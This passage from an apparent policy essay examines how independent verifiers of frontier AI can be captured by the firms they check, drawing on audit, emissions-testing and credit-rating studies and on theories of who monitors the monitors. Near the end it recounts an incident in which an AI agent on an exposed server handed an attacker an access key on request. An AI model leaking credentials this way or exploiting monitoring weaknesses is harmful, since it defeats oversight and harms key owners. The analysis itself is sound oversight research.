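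### Referees chosen by the players

An obvious objection is that developers would hire their own monitors. Even with a government licence, an IVO will want its clients to come back. California's ban on payments that depend on the result deals with the crudest form of this pressure, but a developer could still pay the agreed fee, receive a critical report and use a different IVO the next year. Frontier developers are also few. An IVO with three of them paying equal fees would lose a third of its income if one left, whereas one restaurant closing hardly affects a restaurant inspector.

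Letting companies choose their monitor can also defeat the purpose of having several. Adding monitors makes detection more likely when each can expose a violation, but it makes violations easier to hide when a company needs only one favourable certificate. Suppose each of Connecticut's five IVOs would wrongly approve a certain dangerous model 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A developer that had to use an IVO the state picked at random would have a 20% chance of approval. If it could try each IVO in turn until one approved the model, its chance would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, even if no IVO were corrupt. Requiring developers to disclose every refusal would make shopping for approval much harder, but neither SB 813 nor the Connecticut act expressly does so.

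Defenders of licensing reasonably answer that the government can change what the IVOs compete on. An IVO that could lose its whole business over one bad certificate should hesitate to please a client. In Ball's version, the client should hesitate too, because it and everyone else the IVO had certified would lose their legal protection. The government could also assign IVOs instead of letting developers choose them, and pay them from a common fund, as an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat did.

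Revoking a licence, like the sanctions at the top of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, may be too drastic for a government to carry out. If one IVO had certified the three largest developers, all three would lose their certificates at once, and a government that depended on their models might issue a warning instead. Assigning and paying the IVOs centrally is a better answer, though it requires more from the government and leaves less of the market. Neither California nor Connecticut has chosen to do this.

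### Making insurers do the checking

Some critics would replace certificates with compulsory insurance. The American law professor Gabriel Weil set out much of the case in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would make developers of dangerous systems liable for the harm they cause, even if they took reasonable care, and require them to insure against it. An insurer that must pay for accidents has a motive to find out how likely they are, and it can refuse to cover a developer it does not trust.

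Suppose a developer must carry $1 billion of insurance. If the chance of a claim for the full amount is 1% a year, the insurer's expected loss is $10 million a year. If the developer's safety work reduces the chance to 0.2%, the expected loss falls to $2 million, and competing insurers should pass most of the $8 million saving on to the developer. An insurer that believes a false assurance of safety will charge too little and lose money, whereas an IVO that believes it still collects its fee.

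Insurance has worked this way before. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured because it would have to pay if they blew up. It could also learn from experience, because boilers exploded fairly often.

Insurers know much less about frontier AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley were among the insurers asking American regulators for permission to offer policies that excluded AI-related liabilities. If insurers are this cautious about ordinary business uses, a law requiring cover for catastrophes might lead to very high premiums or no offers at all. Some supporters of compulsory insurance would accept that result, because they think a risk may not be worth taking if nobody will insure it at any price. But the requirement would then amount to a ban, which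 a legislature could pass openly instead.

A deeper problem is that an insurer with a $1 billion policy loses the same amount whether the damage comes to $1 billion or $1 trillion, so it has no financial reason to prevent the larger disaster rather than the smaller one. Weil's ingenious reply is to have courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes modest harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe, with the amount reflecting that risk. The developer and its insurer would then pay for some of the risk before a catastrophe, while both still had money. This works only if there are near misses and courts can recognize them.

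Nuclear power suggests another solution. American law requires the operator of a large reactor to carry about $500 million of private insurance. If the damage from an accident exceeds that, every operator must contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total available to roughly $16 billion. Congress would have to decide who pays for anything beyond that. Because each operator loses money if another has a serious accident, each has a reason to care how the others behave. A similar pool for AI would give developers this reason, which they mostly lack today, but it would also give them a shared interest in persuading a court that AI was not to blame.

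Liability insurance and Ball's scheme conflict. If a certificate protects a developer from lawsuits, the developer's insurer has less to lose when the certificate is wrong, so the premium no longer reflects the danger. The weaker laws that California and Connecticut passed mostly avoid this conflict, because a certified developer can still lose a lawsuit.

IVOs could therefore work for the insurers. An insurer that covered a developer could choose and pay the IVO, demand the access that the state laws do not guarantee, and refuse cover if the developer did not grant it. This would remove much of the IVO's reason to please the developer for harms that the insurer could afford to pay for. For larger harms, the public would still bear most of the loss, and the government would need its own inspectors.

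## Does competition make monitors stricter or more lenient?

The importance of who hires an IVO depends on how much hired monitors favor their clients, which economists have measured in several industries. Researchers can retest a factory's smoke, or wait to see whether a company with a good credit rating defaults, so the evidence here is better than on most of the questions that divide the three positions.

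### The price of a strict report

Suppose an auditor finds that a client has broken the rules. A truthful report will lose the client, who would have paid 5 in future fees. A false report will keep the client, but if somebody exposes it, the auditor will lose 20 in fines and other business. If *q* is the chance of exposure, an auditor without scruples tells the truth when

20*q* ≥ 5,

which means that exposure must be at least 25% likely. The threshold is simply the fees at stake divided by the loss from exposure.

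If a regulator assigns the auditor instead, and the client can neither dismiss nor rehire it, the auditor loses nothing by reporting truthfully. The threshold falls to zero, so any real chance of exposure is enough to deter a false report. In practice the threshold will be a little higher, because inventing figures is cheaper than measuring. If an honest test costs 1 more than a made-up one, exposure must be at least 5% likely. The client may also offer a bribe, though it would then have to pay for a favorable report that it used to get for free by threatening to leave.

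Competition among hired monitors can raise the threshold, meaning how likely exposure must be before an auditor will tell the truth, in two ways. First, it lets a client respond to a strict report by hiring another auditor. An auditor with no rivals loses nothing by being strict. If a client worth 5 has an even chance of finding a more lenient rival, the auditor expects to lose 2.5, so the threshold is 12.5% when exposure costs 20. Second, rivals may take some of the auditor's other clients, which leaves it with less to lose from exposure. If exposure costs only 10, an auditor who is sure to lose a client worth 5 will tell the truth only if exposure is at least 50% likely, compared with 25% when exposure costs 20.

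The sum is reversed when clients need a certificate that sceptics will believe, because an auditor then loses business by being lenient.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to have a yearly audit. A private auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollution and sends the results to the state regulator. As safeguards, the court that set up the scheme barred audit firms from serving the same factory for more than three years running and made them liable to lose their certificates for false reports. But the factory chose and paid its auditor. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480), although a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

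Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. Their sample was 473 small and medium-sized plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them in textiles. They chose 233 plants at random for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

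- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered a proper audit and left a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' plant readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

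Near the end, the colleges also re-checked some plants still under the old system, where auditors were not expecting it, and found the audits very unreliable. For airborne particles such as soot and dust, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, while the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors also often reported readings just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, presumably because a narrow pass attracts less attention than a very low reading.

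| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Auditors' particle readings that fell just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-checked particle readings that fell just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Duflo and colleagues found that audit firms working under both systems in the same year reported more pollution at the plants they had been assigned than at the plants that had hired them, so the improvement did not come from attracting better auditors.

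The plants under the new system then became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than that of the other plants. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The improvement also came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. The regulator's habits explain this rather well, because plants cleaned up when an honest report was likely to get them punished. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

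The experiment can't show which of the changes made auditors report more honestly. Every plant under the new system got an assigned auditor, central payment, a higher fee and re-checks together, and the sample was too small to test each change separately. The timing suggests that the bonus for accuracy had some effect, because reported pollution at these plants fell through the first year and then jumped as soon as the bonus began. But auditors had been reporting more honestly from the start, so the bonus cannot explain all of the improvement.

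Duflo and colleagues argue that each measure would have been weak alone. Given only a higher fee, auditors could have taken the money and carried on as before. With re-checks but no assignment, an auditor who wanted to be rehired would still have gained from a reputation for leniency. In the earlier example, a 20% chance of exposure gives an expected loss of 4. That is too little to keep a hired auditor honest when the client is worth 5, but more than enough for an assigned auditor who saves only 1 by cheating.

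The reform cost an estimated $1,300 per plant and brought an estimated $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution, though both figures are tentative. Two years is too short to know whether plants would eventually have corrupted the colleges.

### Garages that test exhaust fumes

In Gujarat, clients lost the power to choose their monitor. Vehicle testing gives a closer look at what happens when clients gain more monitors to choose from. In New York State, drivers take their cars to private garages for an emissions test. The state fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't attract customers by charging less, but they can attract them by passing cars that ought to fail.

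*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce et al., 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. After a failed test, a driver was 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. The test fee is trivial, but the driver may also take repair work elsewhere. The owner of a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee could expect to spend over $2,200 a year on service and repairs, about half of it gross profit for the garage. An 11% chance of losing that work would cost the garage about $120 a year in expected gross profit.

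A garage that wrongly passed 20 such cars would protect roughly $2,400 a year. In 2010, the state suspended or revoked the licences of 175 garages, or about 1.5% of the number in the sample. If a dishonest garage faced only that average risk, cheating would be profitable unless losing its licence cost more than about $160,000. The real risk for a cheat was probably higher, since the state's inspectors presumably did not pick targets at random, but the deterrent was still weak.

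Bennett and colleagues found that each extra competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. As only 7% of cars failed, this means that one more rival let through roughly one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise have failed. That is a small effect, and busy neighbourhoods may have healthier cars, so the more persuasive evidence is where the effect appeared:

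- Garages that served only their own fleets, such as police cars, did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours. They had no customers to lose.
- The effect was almost entirely among cars built before 2001, which had a looser test that mechanics could cheat more easily.
- Garages in their first year responded about four times as strongly as established ones. They had few regular customers and could not attract new ones with a lower price.

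The last result is awkward for anyone who hopes that new entrants will clean up a market for monitors.

*Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026), a study of Chile, suggests that the effect in New York was small because most garages there already had plenty of competition. In Chile, the government decides how many firms may inspect cars in each area, and about half of the areas have only one. The study covers more than 15 million inspections of older cars during a period when the government let new firms into some areas. When a competitor arrived, the chance that a car passed its whole inspection at an existing firm rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for the emissions test alone rose from about 90% to 95%, so firms rejected half as many polluting cars. Fine-particle pollution in the area rose by about 20%.

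The change was largest where a firm lost its monopoly, and further competitors added little. Pass rates began to rise at least six months before the new firm opened, apparently because the existing firm wanted a reputation for easy passes by the time drivers had a choice. Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to the crowded market in Santiago and also found almost no effect, although other evidence showed that firms there were cheating.

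They recommend giving each area to a single firm and making firms compete for the contract. A firm that cheated would gain no customers and would risk losing its contract. Drivers might not get worse service from a monopoly, since the only improvement recorded after competitors arrived was that inspections took 26% less time, which might only mean that inspectors were looking less carefully. The recommendation relies on the government to run honest auctions and to notice when the monopolist becomes lazy. It also suits a routine test better than one where inspectors still have to invent the methods.

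### When Fitch joined the credit raters

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. The best grade is AAA, and bonds below a certain grade count as speculative. The company that issues the bonds usually pays for the rating, although investors rely on it. For decades two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), dominated the business. Many policymakers thought more competition would improve ratings.

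Moody's and S&P faced more competition when a smaller rating agency, Fitch, expanded. In the typical industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares how Moody's and S&P's ratings changed in industries where Fitch grew faster with how they changed where it grew more slowly.

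The two older agencies became more generous where Fitch grew most. When Fitch's market share was 14 percentage points higher, about one company in five had a rating one step better, such as A instead of A−. The estimate fell to one in nine when Becker and Milbourn compared each company with itself over time, and it was one in 17 for individual bonds. The effect was stronger among companies with a lot of debt, which had the most to gain from a better rating.

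Ratings were also less informative where Fitch had a larger market share. This may do more harm than a general rise in grades, which investors could adjust for if they knew about it. The link between a bond's rating and its market yield was about a third weaker in industries where Fitch was strong than in those where it was weak. In one test, speculative companies were 7.7 times as likely as higher-rated ones to default within three years when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

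Companies were probably not shopping around for the best rating, because Moody's and S&P rated almost every corporate bond whether or not the issuer paid. Becker and Milbourn think competition made a good reputation less valuable. An agency pays for accuracy now but is rewarded over many years, because it may take a decade or more to find out that a rating was wrong. If a rival will take part of that future business, the agency gains less from being accurate. This corresponds to the drop from 20 to 10 in the auditor's possible loss.

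Fitch did not choose its industries at random, so some other factor could have both attracted it and made the ratings worse. Becker and Milbourn tested the most obvious candidates, such as a boom in borrowing, and found no sign of them. Their study covers ordinary corporate bonds, not the mortgage securities whose ratings failed badly in the financial crisis.

Shopping is a more serious possibility for securities of that kind, because an issuer can prevent an agency from rating them by withholding the information it needs. In *Reputations and Credit Ratings*, Baghai and Becker found that S&P eased its standards relative to other agencies after a procedural mistake lost it much of the market for rating bonds backed by commercial mortgages. Issuers then began to hire S&P again, though less often than before. Alternative Credit Investor's *Insurers and private credit* (2025) described continuing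 concern that ratings of private loans might be "systemically inflated" after the American car lender Tricolor collapsed. One agency, however, had warned before the collapse that it might downgrade Tricolor.

### Rivals with a reason to be strict

Competition from an agency with different customers had the opposite effect. Egan-Jones, a small American firm, sells its ratings to investors. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating*, found that the quality of S&P's ratings improved after Egan-Jones began to cover the same companies. According to the CFA Institute's digest of the same title (2014), the study followed 588 companies between 1999 and 2011, and S&P's ratings became about three times as responsive to changes in default risk. Share prices also fell further when S&P downgraded a company, which suggests that investors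 found its downgrades more informative.

S&P seems to have changed its ratings only where Egan-Jones had given the company a lower grade. If S&P had been copying a better-informed rival, it would have followed the higher grades too. S&P seems more likely to have feared looking slow when a company got into trouble. Companies still paid S&P, but a lenient rating had become easier to expose. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* describes a similar effect on the companies, whose managers volunteered more bad news once Egan-Jones covered them. This is close to what Milgrom and Roberts predicted would happen when a rival will publish the evidence anyway.

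The evidence that investors should pay for all ratings is weak. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones with three agencies that issuers pay. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones. Fitch was more lenient, and its accuracy was similar or worse. This does not contradict Xia, because a rival can keep a larger agency careful without producing better ratings itself.

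Investors may also want lenient ratings. A fund that already owns a bond may not want it rated as risky, especially if the fund's rules would then force it to sell. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises research in which investors' preferences seemed likely to bias the ratings they paid for, although scrutiny from a company's other investors could counteract the bias. Payment by the issuer may even have some benefit, because a company tells more to an agency it has hired. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* looks at the early 1970s, when Moody's and S&P began to charge issuers, and finds that their more optimistic ratings predicted higher profits later.

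A new agency can also be strict when the companies it rates pay it. In *Information effect of entry into credit ratings market*, Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012) studied insurance companies, which only A.M. Best rated until S&P entered the market. S&P set tougher standards and targeted the better companies within each of A.M. Best's grades.

Suppose A.M. Best gives an A to every insurer whose chance of failing is between 0.1% and 0.5% a year. Customers who see only the grade will assume each has the average risk, about 0.3%. An insurer at 0.1% would pay a second agency whose A requires a risk below 0.2%, because that grade would distinguish it from riskier insurers. A new agency can therefore make money by being stricter. Becker and Milbourn, whose own results suggest that competition makes agencies more lenient, accept that the second agency made insurers' ratings more informative,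 but note that this finding depends on a particular model of what each rating should have been.

Private monitors are not always more lenient than public regulators. Basten and Kartasheva (2025) found in *Who monitors climate risk of financial institutions?* that A.M. Best judged insurers' exposure to natural disasters more strictly than American regulators did, and that some insurers managed the risk better as a result.

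The difference between insurers and bond issuers probably comes from how people use the ratings. An insurance buyer may need the company to pay a claim in 20 years, and so has reason to prefer a strict rater. Many bond investors were bound by rules that let them hold only bonds rated above the speculative grades, so a borderline company needed a rating above that threshold from whichever agency would give it one. In July 2005 a leading bond index began classifying bonds by the middle rating from Moody's, S&P and Fitch, instead of the lower rating from Moody's and S&P. A bond that only one of the two older agencies rated speculative could now avoid that classification if Fitch rated it above the speculative grades.

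### Andersen, Enron and the auditors' overseer

Financial auditing seemed to have a better safeguard than the market in Gujarat, because each major firm's reputation was worth far more than any client. By 2001, five firms audited nearly all large American companies. One of them, Arthur Andersen, took in about $9.3 billion worldwide that year. The energy company Enron had paid it $52 million in 2000, slightly more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work.

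In February 2001, senior Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They knew that its accounting was aggressive, but they also thought its fees might reach $100 million a year. Weeks later, after Enron complained, Andersen took the specialist Carl Bass off its Enron work because he had objected to some of the accounting. In November Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits by almost $600 million over several years, and in December it went bankrupt. Andersen's staff had meanwhile destroyed large numbers of documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it soon stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, when little of the firm remained.

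Protecting Enron was a very bad risk for Andersen as a whole. Enron's fees of $100 million a year were only about 1% of the firm's revenue, so a chance of exposure of little more than 1% should have been enough to make honesty more profitable. But the partners who dealt with Enron had much more to gain from keeping it as a client, because it was the Houston office's largest, while colleagues worldwide shared the loss. The risk of losing a monitor's reputation restrains its staff only if someone inside the firm makes them protect it.

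Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The act stopped auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audited. It also moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors, though the company still pays the auditor. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, wanted Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but it did not.

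The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), an outside body that checks auditors' work. It is a private nonprofit, but the SEC appoints its members and companies fund it through a compulsory fee, so auditors can't choose it or withhold its funding. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and it can fine them or bar them from auditing public companies.

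The best evidence that inspections improve audits comes from auditors of foreign companies that sell shares in the United States. These auditors must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, but some governments refused to let its inspectors in. In a 2016 paper, Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors the board could inspect with those it could not. He found that auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. Countries that refused inspections may have differed in other ways, and these measures are only indirect signs of a good audit. Still, clients chose and paid the auditors in both groups, so the difference suggests that inspections can help even without changing that arrangement.

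It has not solved the problem. In 2023, more than 20 years after Enron, the board's inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion in 46% of the audits they reviewed. In 2024 the figure was 39% overall and about 20% for the four largest firms. The board tends to pick risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. An audit with too little evidence may also have reached the right conclusion.

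Auditors have also tried to evade scrutiny by the board that inspects their work. KPMG, one of the four large firms left after Andersen's collapse, hired former board employees who brought confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG staff then reviewed their work on those audits again. The SEC fined the firm $50 million in 2019. The episode raises the separate problem of who should oversee the board, but it also suggests that KPMG took the inspections seriously.

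### Choosing, paying and re-checking

The power to choose the monitor seems to matter more than who pays it, though reformers tend to worry most about payment. Drivers in Chile paid the inspection firm whether or not it had a nearby rival, and the firm became lenient when they could go elsewhere. Investors who pay for their own ratings do not reliably get better ones. Payment still matters when it gives the client a way to punish an honest report, or when the fee is too low for the monitor to do the work, as it was in Gujarat. A regulator that assigned monitors but let clients bargain over the fee might therefore gain very little.

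Taking away the client's choice of auditor is also not enough. An assigned auditor has no reason to flatter the client, but still has little reason to go out and inspect unless someone re-checks the work. Fewer re-checks are needed when the client has less influence over the auditor, so a government that cannot afford many should be especially reluctant to let companies pick their monitors. Adding more hired monitors before changing who chooses them is likely to weaken the checks.

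Competition improved monitoring when the newcomer gained by being stricter, either because investors were paying it or because the best companies wanted to stand out. These conditions are narrower than advocates of competing monitors usually assume. Even then, competition helps most with faults that somebody can eventually verify. Inspectors can repeat a smoke reading ten days later, and a bond either pays or defaults, but catastrophes are too rare to expose a careless judgement. For a hired monitor judging that kind of risk, *q* may be close to zero, and a false report would then be worth making for almost any fee.

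## Who monitors the monitors?

The re-checks in Gujarat could keep auditors honest only if the college staff who made them were fairly honest themselves. If factories had begun to bribe the colleges, somebody would have had to check the colleges too. Those new checkers could also need checking, and so on without end, which is the most general objection to replacing trustworthy actors with monitors.

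### The regress argument

The argument takes Hume's knave principle literally. Suppose that anyone with power will abuse it unless somebody monitors them. Monitoring is also a kind of power, since a monitor can take a bribe, invent an accusation or simply stay at home, so every monitor needs a monitor. Follow the chain up from a company to its auditor, then to whoever re-checks the audits, and so on. One of three things must happen:

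- The chain goes on for ever.
- It stops at somebody whom nobody monitors.
- It returns to somebody who is already in it, and so forms a circle.

A chain of monitors cannot keep adding new people forever, because the population is finite. In a town of 1,000 where everyone has a monitor, a chain of 1,001 names must include somebody twice. Doing without trust altogether therefore requires a circle of monitors. If circles fail, the chain must end with someone who behaves well unwatched, so monitors cannot fully replace trustworthy actors.

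### Hurwicz on guardians

The economist Leonid Hurwicz shared a Nobel prize in 2007 for work on mechanism design, which studies how to write rules so that self-interested people produce the result the designer wants. In his prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) asked who would enforce such rules. The title comes from the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it useless to set guards over an unfaithful wife because the guards were no more trustworthy than she was. Some five centuries earlier, a character in Plato's *Republic* had called it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. Hurwicz thought modern officials clearly did need guarding, but he was less pessimistic than Juvenal about whether it could work.

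Even good rules need someone to enforce them. Economists often look for rules under which nobody gains by switching to another permitted move, but people can also make forbidden moves. A bidder in a well-designed auction may gain nothing by changing their bid but a good deal by bribing the auctioneer. Someone has to prevent the bribe, and that person has temptations too.

Hurwicz saw several ways the regress could end. Some need no guardian, such as the spikes in car parks that slash the tyres of drivers who use the wrong exit. He put more weight on people he called intervenors, whose ethics rule out corruption and who have enough power or standing to make lower guardians behave. He thought they were "rare, but not non-existent", and that well-run societies try to make them judges and rulers.

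But he also argued that enforcement could succeed without them. Suppose the officials who enforce a safety law are corrupt, and so are their supervisors. If the supervisors are elected, voters can remove them, which gives the supervisors a selfish reason to make the officials do their jobs. The officials in turn police the voters, so the monitoring forms a circle.

In Hurwicz's other example, which involved no election, staff at an agency took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Higher judicial officials set up a sting that led to arrests, which helped the officials' careers and protected them from blame. Hurwicz gave no names or dates and could only infer the officials' motives. The example makes it plausible that ambition can end a chain of corruption, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

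### When a circle holds

In Hurwicz's simplest circle of monitors, guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3. Hurwicz said this works if watching people is enough to make them honest, but that is most of what a sceptic doubts.

Suppose instead that a guard loses 1 by watching carefully and 10 if caught being lazy, and that a careful watcher catches a lazy guard half the time. A guard with a careful watcher expects to lose 5 by being lazy, so makes the effort. If the watcher is lazy, the guard loses nothing by being lazy too, so doesn't bother. The circle can therefore settle with everyone careful or everyone lazy under the same rules.

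One honest guard is enough to keep the whole circle careful. If guard 3 is careful as a matter of conscience, guard 2 has to be careful, and then so does guard 1. The circle would collapse if guard 3 retired, though an outsider might conclude that it depends entirely on self-interest.

Bribery is harder to deal with. Strulovici (2021) objected in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* that Hurwicz's circle looks open to collusion, partly because monitors have indirect control over the people who monitor them. If guard 1 steals some of the treasure and guard 2 notices, they can split it. Guard 3 ought to report guard 2, but answers to guard 1. All three can take a share, which leaves nobody to report the theft.

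Bruno Strulovici, an economist at Northwestern University, later studied a chain in which a new monitor checks each previous one. Suppose a thief faces a fine of 10. A monitor with proof needs a reward of at least 10 for reporting it, or both would gain by hiding the proof and splitting the money saved. But a reward of 10 also gives the monitor a reason to invent a theft. If the next monitor detects invented accusations half the time, the fine for making one must be at least 20. That next monitor then needs a reward of at least 20 to resist a bribe, which requires a fine of 40, and the amounts keep doubling. The eleventh monitor would need a reward of more than 10,000.

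Strulovici proved that honest monitoring is impossible in such a chain if the monitors have no ethical motives, neighbours can bribe one another, investigations sometimes fail and there is any limit on rewards. Strulovici concluded that "no one" will guard the guardians under those conditions.

The proof assumes that neighbours in the chain can always agree on a bribe and keep to the deal, which real criminals often fail to do. Voters may also complete a circle of monitors better than a third guard would, because bribing millions of people to stay silent is expensive and hard to hide. The bigger problem with voters is that they notice so little.

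### Questions with known answers

Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, proposed a way to check a monitor without adding another. The person in charge, or principal, secretly arranges some violations and pays the monitor for reporting them. An earlier version (Rahman, 2010) introduces the idea with Ann, a restaurant owner too busy to count the till herself, and Bob, whose job is to count it every night and tell her whether it matches the bills. If Ann pays Bob a bonus for finding a mismatch, he will report one without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie, but no reason to count either.

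So Ann secretly takes money from the till on, say, one night in ten. She pays Bob $90 if he reports a mismatch on a night when she took money, and $10 if he reports a match on a night when she did not. She pays nothing for a wrong report. Suppose Bob minds the effort of counting as much as losing $5.

| What Bob does | Pay on an ordinary night | Pay on a test night | Average per night, after the effort of counting |
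|---|---|---|---|
| Counts and tells the truth | $10 | $90 | $13 |
| Always reports a match | $10 | $0 | $9 |
| Always reports a mismatch | $0 | $90 | $9 |

Bob does best by counting, because he can't otherwise know which answer Ann will pay for. The scheme can also catch real thieves. Suppose a waiter steals on another 2% of nights. Ann's rule pays Bob nothing for reporting these thefts, since she took no money on those nights. But when Bob finds money missing, he can't tell who took it, and the odds are five to one that it was Ann. Reporting the missing money earns him $75 on average and hiding it earns him less than $2, so he reports it, and Ann learns of the theft because she knows she didn't take the money.

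Rahman gives many examples of such tests. American airport security puts images of bombs on baggage inspectors' screens, and government investigators have smuggled nuclear material across the border to test the patrols. Police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near officers to see whether the officers would hand them in.

These tests also work where real disasters are rare, because an inspector who may never see a real bomb can still be tested with many fake ones. A government could test AI evaluators in a similar way by having a developer plant a known flaw in a copy of a model, then checking whether an evaluator finds it. This would show whether the evaluator was looking, but not whether it could find a danger nobody had thought to plant.

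### Can Bob trust Ann?

Strulovici (2020), in *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?*, points out that Rahman's method suits cases where faking a violation does little harm, the principal is bound to keep promises, and the principal cannot collude with the people being monitored. Ann could easily break her promise. On every test night she owes Bob $90, which she could keep by denying that she took anything. Bob can't prove otherwise, and he may stop counting once he suspects her.

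The tests also have to stay secret. Rahman accepts that the scheme breaks down if workers tell the monitor what the principal has asked them to do. In the restaurant, a thieving waiter could confess to Bob. Bob would then know that Ann had not taken the money, so he would earn $10 by reporting a match and nothing by telling the truth.

Testing less often makes the promise harder to believe, because each payment has to be larger. If Ann took money on only one night in a hundred, she would have to offer Bob at least $500 for spotting it, and would have more to gain by not paying him.

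Rahman has a partial answer. In a version with two workers and a monitor, the three make all the payments to one another. The principal spends nothing and has no reason to lie about the tests, so Rahman concludes that "nobody needs to monitor the principal". But a principal with nothing at stake also has no selfish reason to turn down a small bribe. The scheme still depends on trust, although the principal needs to be disinterested rather than virtuous. A disinterested principal is probably easier to find, but a government that wants its own country's AI companies to win may not be one.

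### The theft of METR's key

Monitors can also fail without being dishonest. The evaluator METR disclosed on 31 August 2026 that an attacker had stolen one of its access keys in March (METR 2026). Such a key lets a program use a developer's AI models at the key owner's expense.

A METR researcher had put the key on a personal cloud server that ran AI agents. The researcher had built the server's app with AI-written code, and a fault in the app switched off the login without warning, so anyone on the internet could reach the server for several days. The attacker asked one of the agents for the key, got it, and used it for three weeks.

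The attacker used credits worth about $600,000. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* noted that this was their commercial value rather than a direct loss, because the developer had given METR the credits for free. METR therefore had no bill to watch, which helps explain why it took so long to notice the attack. It also could not set a spending limit on the key. Its staff were used to running huge tests and seeing spurious error messages, so heavy use did not look strange.

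The key worked only for publicly available models, and METR believes the thief saw nothing sensitive. In May, a bug in METR's public website came closer to exposing secrets. It opened a way into unpublished evaluation data, including some sensitive material that was there by accident. Attackers were probing METR's systems at the time, including that part of the site, but apparently missed the bug. METR paid a reward to the independent security researcher who found and reported it.

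METR deserves credit for publishing all this. It has since hired a security lead, added spending alerts where it could and separated its public website from its internal systems. But outsiders know about the incidents mainly from METR's own account, so they rely largely on its candour. Calif, which validated METR's findings on the theft, is METR's security consultant and so a hired monitor. METR also showed the post to several of the AI companies it works with before publication and made minor wording changes in response, though I would not read anything sinister into that.

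A monitor's weaknesses can also reduce its access. Nothing suggests that METR hid anything, but AI companies now have a legitimate reason to hesitate before sharing secrets with an evaluator, and a company with something to hide can give the same reason.

### How much trust is enough

The regress argument shows that a society cannot rely on monitors alone unless it has a circle of monitors, each checking the next, that resists both laziness and bribery. The argument does not establish how much trust is needed, or in whom.

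Strulovici (2020) considers an athlete whose two blood samples go to two laboratories, one after the other. The second laboratory has the last sample, so nobody can contradict it, and it can report whatever suits it. The first laboratory then has nothing to fear from the second one's report, so it has no reason to be truthful either. Even 1,000 samples would not help, because self-interested laboratories would foresee that the evidence must eventually run out, and the same reasoning would apply to each earlier laboratory, back to the first.

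The outcome changes if people think a later checker might be honest. An auditor then weighs the gain from a false report against the risk of exposure, as a hired auditor does, but exposure now depends on the final checker being honest. If the auditor gains 5 by lying and the chance of an honest checker is only one in a hundred, the penalty must be 500 to deter the lie. A small chance of an honest checker can be enough when the gain from lying is small, but not when a false report is worth billions to a client who will share the proceeds.

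People also have to believe that a monitor is honest. Strulovici notes that an honest monitor whom everyone thinks corrupt cannot keep others honest, because nobody treats the monitor's findings as evidence of wrongdoing. A scandal at the top of a chain of monitors can therefore make those lower down less honest, even if the accusations are false.

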